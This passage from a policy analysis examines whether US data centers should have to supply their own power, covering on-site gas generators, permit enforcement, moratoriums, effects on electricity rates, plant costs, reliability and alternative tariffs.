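Exempting temporary equipment from air permits also gives developers who have to open within months a reason to call their generators temporary. In Memphis, local officials treated xAI's turbines as exempt if they stayed in one place for less than a year, but environmental groups disputed that interpretation of the rules.

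In Vineland, New Jersey, the data center company DataOne installed generators without permits. State inspectors found no generators there in December 2025 and 62 on July 29, 2026. *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026) reports that the news organization Floodlight flew a thermal camera over the site in August and saw 45 of the generators running. On September 22, the state fined DataOne $1.07 million, its largest fine against a data center. It gave the company 45 days to get permits or shut the generators down, and let them run in the meantime.

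DataOne disputes the state's decision on the generators but says it will apply for permits. It plans to replace the generators with fuel cells and says it has approval for them. Bruce Buckheit, who once ran air enforcement at EPA, told Floodlight he suspected the company was relieved.

The $1.07 million fine was less than the data center would earn in one day once open. The 62 generators can produce nearly 123 MW, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine Over 62 Gas Generators* (2026). At $8 million per megawatt a year, that much computing would bring in about $2.7 million a day, or $1.2 million after running costs. *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility* (Hayes, 2026) reports that the first phase was due to open later in 2026. DataOne also had deadlines to meet, because the site's computing will go to Microsoft in nine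 stages under a $17.4 billion contract, and seven of them depend on on-site gas power arriving in 2026, according to Cleanview's account of delayed projects.

In July 2026, EPA made off-grid power plants easier to build by announcing guidance that exempts them from the Acid Rain Program, part of the Clean Air Act (EPA, 2026). They qualify because they neither sell electricity nor have to report to the Energy Department as generators. The guidance addresses only that program, which mainly targets sulfur dioxide, although the headline *EPA says power for data centers can sidestep pollution laws* (McLaughlin, 2026) is broader. Gas contains little sulfur, so the main benefit for a gas plant is probably avoiding the program's monitoring and reporting requirements.

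The guidance may also give developers a reason to stay off the grid, because EPA warns that a plant may become subject to the program if it connects later.

### Banning on-site fossil power

Some groups want local governments to ban these plants. The AI Now Institute's *Prohibit Off-Grid and “Behind-the-Meter” Power Generation* argues that on-site power lets data centers avoid investing in the shared grid. It recommends approving a data center only where the local grid can support it. Sites that bring their own renewable power might be exempted, but the institute warns that the renewable power developers promise often arrives late or not at all.

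The health case for a ban is based on local air pollution. Ramanan (2026), in *“Bring Your Own Power” Can’t Fix Data Centers’ Emissions Problem*, cites a study that estimated up to 33 early deaths over five years and up to $99 million a year in health costs from on-site turbines at one Virginia data center. Ramanan also reports that the Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, counted at least 74 fossil fuel plants planned to power US data centers directly. Together, the plants would emit 44,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

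By the same count, the plants would emit nearly 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That looks like an upper limit, because at 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, emitting that much would take about 171,000 MW running constantly, but Thomas found about 90,000 MW of planned on-site generation of all kinds.

The main objection to a ban is that it leaves developers waiting for grid power, which may also come from gas or coal. A ban would still tend to move pollution away from the data center's neighbors, but in a region with a seven-year wait, it would delay many projects by that long. On-site renewable power is not an easy substitute because, as Dietrich points out, it needs a lot of land and its output varies.

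Ramanan favors clear emissions limits instead, and thinks developer-supplied power is useful if governments adopt those limits. A state could require the same pollution controls on temporary and permanent generators and refuse to let either start without a permit. Developers could still use fuel cells or turbines with catalytic equipment. Without such limits, a requirement to bring new power supply favors whatever equipment developers can get soonest, especially if the power plant must be running before the data center opens.

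### A condition compared with a pause

A moratorium stops every project, including those that could supply their own power. New York legislators introduced a bill in February 2026 to halt permits for large new data centers for at least three years. A pause gives officials time to plan the grid and write pollution rules, and spares neighbors new generators in the meantime. But it doesn't add any power plants and removes the customers who might have paid for them.

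A three-year pause would cost the most for developers that have already found their own power. A company that could have opened off the grid after two years would lose up to three years of earnings, or $10.8 billion for a 1,000 MW site at the midpoint estimate. A company that faces a seven-year grid wait might lose nothing if it keeps its place in the queue.

An official moratorium has an end date, but a developer facing a condition that nobody can meet, as in Yucaipa or Dublin, may not know how long it will have to wait.

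The effect of a statewide pause also depends on whether the state shares its grid. New York has its own grid operator, so a pause there would hold down demand on the grid that serves its residents. A pause in Pennsylvania alone would protect its residents less, because the state shares PJM's capacity market with other states.

### Who wants data centers sooner, and who wants them later

The federal government presents speed as a security issue. In EPA's announcement, Aaron Szabo, the agency's head of air policy, called keeping US "artificial intelligence dominance" essential to national security and prosperity. On this view, other countries, especially China, gain time to catch up each month a data center waits. Dietrich reports that many Chinese provinces have more generating capacity than they need.

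The argument is strongest against rules that would delay a large share of US computing. If Pennsylvania's condition moves a data center to Texas, the country may lose little time. But under a national rule that required a large turbine for every site, developers might have to wait until 2031 for delivery. A shortage of power plants would eventually limit growth anyway, so a rule that gets more plants built could allow more computing in the 2030s, though less in the 2020s.

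People who think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe may welcome the delay. Companies need large amounts of computing power to train and run advanced models, and electricity is one of the few inputs that governments already regulate. Cleanview's two estimates for the end of 2027 differ by 8,000 MW, so delays to on-site plants alone could hold back a lot of computing.

But a power supply condition is a poor tool for that purpose. It applies equally to data centers that train advanced AI and those that store medical records or stream video. A company short of power could give its most advanced models priority and cut back elsewhere. The richest AI companies can best afford their own plants, so a condition might slow their smaller competitors more. And if the rule comes with faster permits or earlier grid access, it could speed up the projects that worry these critics most.

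## Effects on bills, project cost and financial risk

Supporters of requiring data centers to bring new power supply argue that new demand raises prices when supply is slow to respond, that existing customers did not cause the increase, and that the developer can afford to pay. Through 2024, however, data centers seem to have lowered average US rates slightly. The argument is much stronger in a region that has run out of spare capacity, as PJM has. A developer's ability to pay depends largely on whether it also owns the chips, which cost far more than a gas plant.

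### How new demand can lower rates

An electricity bill covers the fixed cost of the grid as well as energy. Suppose a region sells 100 million MWh a year. Its fixed costs of $8 billion a year come to $80 per MWh and energy costs $40, so the average rate is $120. Data centers then buy another 10 million MWh a year and push the price of energy up 7 percent, to about $43. The effect on the average rate depends on how much the region must spend on new plants and lines.

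| New fixed costs per year | Fixed cost per MWh | Energy per MWh | Average rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $73 | $43 | $116 | −4% |
| $500 million | $77 | $43 | $120 | None |
| $1.5 billion | $86 | $43 | $129 | +8% |

A region with spare capacity resembles the case in the table's first row, and one that has to build quickly at high prices is closer to the case in the last. E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices* gives North Dakota as an example of a state that had spare capacity.

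Until recently, most of the country seems to have been near the first row. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that the growth of data centers from 2019 to 2024 left average residential rates about 6 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Earlier research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found smaller price increases in states where demand grew, but that could be because developers choose states with cheap power. To rule that out, Watten and colleagues used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Fiber-optic cables largely follow those highways, so states with more of them attracted more data centers. The plan should have little other effect on today's rates, after adjusting for population and economic output.

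The highway data only weakly predict where data centers are, although Watten and colleagues used a test designed for that problem. Comparing states can also miss an increase that affects all of them. A data center in Virginia raises PJM's capacity price in Ohio and New Jersey too, so Virginia's rates may not stand out. The researchers found no effects on neighboring states, but they call that test quite weak.

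Their data also end before PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025. US residential rates roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose 6 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to Latitude Media. In a summary of the study, Watten and colleagues warn that turbine backlogs, transformer shortages, tariffs on solar panels and slow permits could reverse their result. It could also reverse if utilities build for data centers that never open.

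### What happens when supply is slow

*Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), estimates that by 2025 data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9 percent nationally and 15 percent in northern Virginia. In its preferred scenario, the national effect reaches 12.3 percent by 2028. Retail rates can fall even when wholesale prices rise, because the wholesale price is only part of the bill.

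Prices can jump when demand rises because grid operators run the cheapest plants first. Once those are at full output, the next megawatt comes from an older or less efficient plant, and its higher cost sets the price for all the power sold in that hour. New plants would lower the price, but they take time to build. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which covers US counties from 2010 to 2024, finds a lag of about three years between a county's first data center and the response in local generating capacity. A county is a small area for measuring that response, because a data center can draw on plants hundreds of miles away.

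The best evidence for requiring a plant near the data center comes from Texas. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled 371 announced projects that would together draw 38,900 MW by 2030. They calculated the cheapest set of new plants, batteries and power lines, then estimated the resulting cost to households from May to October.

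| Case, using 2023 weather | Increase per kWh | Household using 1,200 kWh a month |
|---|---|---|
| New gas plants only where gas plants already stand | 1.64 cents | $19.70 |
| New gas plants also allowed beside data centers | 0.92 cents | $11.00 |

Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase in the first case, and charges for power lines caused the rest. Building next to the data centers cut the total by 44 percent, mostly by lowering wholesale prices. With weather from other years, the increase in the first case ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

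This supports a strict rule on location, but not necessarily one-for-one matching. With 2023 weather, the cheapest plan put 26,900 MW of gas plants at the data center sites, about 12,000 MW less than the data centers' demand. But if plants beside data centers cost 25 percent more than the model assumed, building more transmission became cheaper again.

Households could face most of the price increase even if most of the announced data centers are never built. With only a quarter of them, wholesale prices would add 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of them.

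### Whether existing customers caused the increase

PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half the cost of four capacity auctions to data centers, but plant retirements and rating changes also contributed. Outside PJM, other causes matter more. Latitude Media cites the Berkeley researchers' finding that utilities have spent heavily on replacing old poles and wires and on recovering from extreme weather. It also describes a Google-supported Columbia University report that blames poor planning and slow permitting and says growing demand makes each problem worse.

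Every customer who uses power at the peak contributes to a shortage. If a region is 500 MW short, removing one 500 MW data center would end the shortage, but so would 250,000 households each cutting their use by 2 kilowatts. Charging only the data center therefore assumes that existing customers have a prior claim to the current plants. Utilities don't usually give existing customers that priority. A new hospital or housing development pays the same rates as its neighbors and doesn't have to bring a power plant.

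A data center differs from most new customers mainly in how much power it needs and how soon. Planners can account for a few thousand new homes a year in their ordinary forecasts, but within two years one data center can add as much demand as a city. That is a reason for a special rule, though it applies equally to a very large factory. It also doesn't justify exempting a data center that opened in 2024 while making an identical one that opens in 2028 pay.

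Data centers may also have covered the cost of serving them until now. E3 found no evidence in the studies it reviewed that other customers had subsidized them. In an earlier analysis of Amazon data centers in four utility territories, it calculated that each site paid its utility, on average, $3.4 million more than it cost to serve.

Kay and colleagues find that about half of the extra money generators receive because of data centers goes to plants that would have run anyway and now earn a higher price. Customers avoid much of this extra cost where a utility owns its plants and charges regulated rates, so the ratepayer argument for requiring new supply is strongest in places like PJM, where the market sets the price.

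### What a matching plant costs

The average US combined-cycle gas plant cost $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025, up from less than $1,500 in 2023 (Saul, *Cost to Build a Natural Gas-Fired Power Plant Surges 66%, BNEF Says*, 2026). The investment bank Lazard's yearly survey, *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (July 2026), gave a range of $1,450 to $2,100 but noted quotes of $2,400 to $2,600 for plants that would open after 2028. A developer who starts now should expect to pay the quoted prices.

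An AI data center costs far more than the power supply needed to serve it. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles many of Nvidia's servers, estimates the cost of a 1,000 MW site with Nvidia's latest chips at up to $47 billion. The table compares that with the cost of building 1,000 MW of accredited capacity, using PJM's 2029/30 ratings and Lazard's prices.

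| Type of plant | Rated output needed | Cost | Share of $47 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas, Lazard's main range | 1,333 MW | $1.9–2.8 billion | 4–6% |
| Combined-cycle gas, recent quotes | 1,333 MW | $3.2–3.5 billion | 7% |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 5,556 MW of solar, 1,072 MW of batteries | $8.1–11.8 billion | 17–25% |
| Nuclear | 1,042 MW | $12.8–18.3 billion | 27–39% |

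The solar farms in this example generate as much electricity in a year as a steady 1,000 MW load uses, if their output averages 18 percent of capacity, as Lazard assumes for PJM. The batteries provide the accredited capacity that the solar farms lack. The data center would still rely on other plants through most nights. Nuclear plants run day and night, but Lazard bases its figures on the only recent US project and assumes that construction takes seven years.

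A gas plant can also cost more than the quote. Craighill (2026), in *Why the true cost of new gas plants is much higher*, an opinion article from the energy group GridLab, argues that pipelines, fuel and gas storage can add about 30 percent to a project's total cost. That would raise the cost of a plant at recent quotes to as much as $4.5 billion, or about 10 percent of the data center's cost. The share would be higher for a cheaper data center. The investment firm Bernstein puts the cost of 1,000 MW of data center capacity at about $35 billion, with generators and turbines making up about 6 percent, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

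These are construction costs, but power is also a small share of yearly costs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a data center with 1,000 MW of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Power accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7 percent, at Epoch's assumed usage and electricity price.

### Large cloud companies and smaller developers

Large cloud companies can usually absorb these costs. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* describes a planned 7,500 MW gas plant in Texas for Amazon data centers, which no rule required. But in June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter of that year. They may therefore have to borrow for power plants as well.

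Smaller developers often build only the data center and lease it to a company that brings its own chips, so a power plant is a much larger share of their project cost. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), assumes that a data center building costs $15 million per megawatt and new power costs $2,500 per kilowatt. At those prices, a 100 MW building costs $1.5 billion, and 133 MW of gas-fired capacity adds $333 million, or 22 percent. The tenant could cover this through higher rent, but a lender may want a signed long-term lease before it finances the plant.

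Small plants also tend to cost more per kilowatt. In Lazard's survey, the cheapest combined-cycle plant is 1,425 MW and the most expensive is 725 MW, and even the smaller one is far too large for a 100 MW data center. A rule that lets several developers share a plant, as Ireland's does, reduces this disadvantage. Letting a developer pay a fee toward capacity that someone else builds would also reduce it.

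Large companies have another advantage if a rule accepts contracts they have already signed. Amazon has more than 40,000 MW of carbon-free projects, according to *A Pledge for Power*, a statement from CEBA, a trade group for corporate energy buyers. A company with that many projects could assign a recent contract to each new data center, while a newcomer would have to find a new plant.

### Whether projects move to places without the rule

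The extra cost of new capacity can be close to the value of Virginia's tax exemption, so requiring it could also influence where a developer builds. In an earlier version of their paper, Kay and colleagues cite research showing that state incentives meaningfully shift data center investment.

But besides cheap power, developers look for fiber-optic lines, skilled workers and a quick grid connection. The same version reports that electricity rates are slightly higher in counties with data centers than in those without. A state that requires data centers to bring new power supply could still attract projects from a state without that requirement if it connects them to the grid sooner.

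Kay and colleagues also find that trade in electricity spreads the price increase to regions with few data centers. A state that drives a project away could therefore lose the tax revenue and construction jobs and still pay part of the increase.

### The spare plants an off-grid site needs

A requirement to bring new power can also raise the total cost of supply if it leads developers to build separate power systems, each with its own spare generators. Suppose a 500 MW data center runs on 50 MW generators, each of which works 95 percent of the time and fails independently of the others. Without spares, the data center has full power only when all ten generators are working, about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10).

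| Units | Total capacity | Time with enough power | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 MW | 60% | About 3,500 |
| 11 | 550 MW | 90% | About 890 |
| 12 | 600 MW | 98.0% | About 170 |
| 13 | 650 MW | 99.7% | About 27 |
| 14 | 700 MW | 99.96% | About 4 |

To limit power shortfalls to four hours a year, the developer needs 40 percent more generating capacity than the data center uses. At Lazard's prices for simple-cycle gas turbines, the four extra units would cost $220 million to $330 million.

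Ten such data centers would need 140 units if each had its own system. If all ten shared a system, they could reach the same reliability with 115, because more than 15 units are very unlikely to fail at once. Needing 25 fewer units would save $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion. The saving comes from sharing the spares, so it is available to any plant on the grid.

A grid connection also lets the owner sell power the data center doesn't need, instead of leaving part of the plant idle. Epoch AI assumes that a data center's computing equipment averages 71 percent of its maximum power use. Lee and Greenbaum expect plants that serve a single site to cost more upfront and run less than plants that serve the whole grid.

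These savings depend on generators failing independently. In a severe cold spell, many gas plants can lose their fuel at once, so sharing helps much less. At PJM's rating, which accounts for this, serving 500 MW of demand takes 847 MW of combustion turbines rather than 700 MW. An off-grid site with 14 units therefore probably has too few unless it stores fuel.

### Competition for turbines and gas

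Requiring data centers to bring new power supply can raise costs for other customers if it increases competition for equipment. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*, reports that buyers are reserving factory slots years ahead. Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, reports that the capacity of US gas plants in development has grown by half to 378,000 MW. If a utility plans 10,000 MW of gas plants for its ordinary customers at $2,500 per kilowatt, a further 10 percent increase in construction costs adds $2.5 billion to what those customers eventually pay.

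The rule causes only part of this competition for turbines. Data centers need power anyway, so someone would eventually order many of the same turbines without it. The rule adds to demand when it leads developers to order earlier, requires more capacity than a shared grid would need, or pushes developers toward gas because they can get a gas plant sooner than a nuclear one.

Gas prices affect customers more widely because gas plants often set the price of electricity. By Lazard's figure for efficient plants, a gas price increase of $1 per million British thermal units (a standard unit of gas) adds about $6.50 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. Fuel for a plant running constantly at 1,000 MW would cost $57 million more a year, and everyone who buys power at a price set by such plants would also pay more. IEEFA, a research group that favors renewable energy, warns in *The misguided stampede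 to build gas power plants* that each new gas plant exposes consumers more to price spikes. Watten and colleagues think data centers probably have a small effect on national gas prices, though they studied a period when there were far fewer data centers.

### Paying for plants that investors would have built anyway

A supply requirement adds less power than it appears to if data center developers contract with plants that would have been built anyway. If a data center contracts for 500 MW and investors would have built 200 MW of that without the contract, the region gains only 300 MW. CEBA reports that corporate buyers have contracted for more than 127,000 MW of clean energy since 2014 and that at least 65,600 MW is operating. Much of the remaining 61,000 MW could open over the next few years, and its buyers could count it toward a new rule that has no cutoff date.

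The condition can also displace other investment. If investors expect data centers to bring enough supply to lower market prices, some will cancel their own projects. While turbines are scarce, a developer who buys one may take another buyer's place in the manufacturer's queue. The region then gains no extra supply, but the data center still takes on the plant's financial risk.

### Who pays if the data center leaves

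Lee and Greenbaum put the useful life of AI chips at four to six years and that of power plants at 25 years or more, so a company could have four or five chances to leave during the life of one plant.

If a data center closes and its developer owns the power plant, the developer and its lenders bear the loss. Other customers may benefit if the plant is connected to the grid, because it adds to the region's spare capacity and holds down prices. An off-grid plant can't supply other customers until its owner gets a grid connection, which may take years. If a utility owns the plant, its other customers can end up paying, as happened with the two coal plants that Ohio subsidized.

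This is a significant advantage of a condition over ordinary utility service, but the developer can weaken it by putting the plant in a separate company with few assets and letting that company go bankrupt. A rule that counts on the plant for reliability would need to keep the plant running after such a bankruptcy.

### Other ways to protect customers

States can protect customers without requiring each developer to bring new power supply. The main alternatives differ in whether they add supply and in who bears the loss if a data center closes.

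| Approach | Who adds supply | Who pays if the data center closes early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the new plant | The developer | The developer and its lenders |
| Minimum-payment tariff | Nobody, unless the tariff covers generation | The data center, up to its minimum payments and exit fee |
| Utility plant with a long contract | The utility | The data center during the contract, then possibly other customers |
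| Interruptible service | Nobody | Nobody, since the utility builds no plant for it |

In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff that sets minimum payments for new data centers above 25 MW in AEP Ohio's territory. A data center must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it requests, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. A company that requests 500 MW and uses 100 MW pays for 425 MW. After the tariff took effect, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW, which suggests that many had been speculative. The tariff protects other customers from paying for unused lines, and better forecasts may lower PJM's capacity price. But the tariff doesn't finance new power plants, because AEP Ohio mainly delivers power that other companies generate.

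**Utility plants.** In August 2025, Louisiana regulators let the utility Entergy build three gas plants, mainly to serve a Meta data center. The plants have a total capacity of 2,262 MW and cost about $3.2 billion. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, but the plants could run for 30 or more. If Entergy recovers the cost evenly over 30 years, about $1.6 billion will remain when the contract ends, before interest. Other customers could owe this if Meta leaves. They could also gain, because the same plants would cost $5.7 billion to build today at $2,500 per kilowatt. Entergy can run the new plants with its others and share reserves among them, so Meta needs fewer spare generators than an off-grid site would.

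This approach depends on a utility that owns power plants and a regulator that approves them. Regulators can refuse, as North Carolina's did when Duke Energy asked to add a gas turbine at one of its plants, according to Industrial Info Resources' *N.C. Decision Could Point to Regulatory Hurdles for Data Centers*.

**Interruptible service.** A 1,000 MW site that agreed to shut down completely during shortages would lose about $913,000 for each hour it was off, assuming yearly revenue of $8 million per megawatt. Seventy hours a year, the upper end of the estimate for constrained sites in *Flexible Data Centers*, would cost it $64 million. If the utility excused the site from paying for capacity, the site would save $119 million a year at PJM's July price. It would come out ahead as long as interruptions stayed below about 130 hours a year, and the limit would be higher if it had backup generators.

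Interruptible service is cheaper than a new plant while shortages are rare. If the region keeps adding data centers without adding plants, the interruptions will grow longer and that advantage will shrink. Interruptible service also does little to limit energy prices during the rest of the year, when the data center runs normally and the grid operator has to use more expensive plants to supply it.
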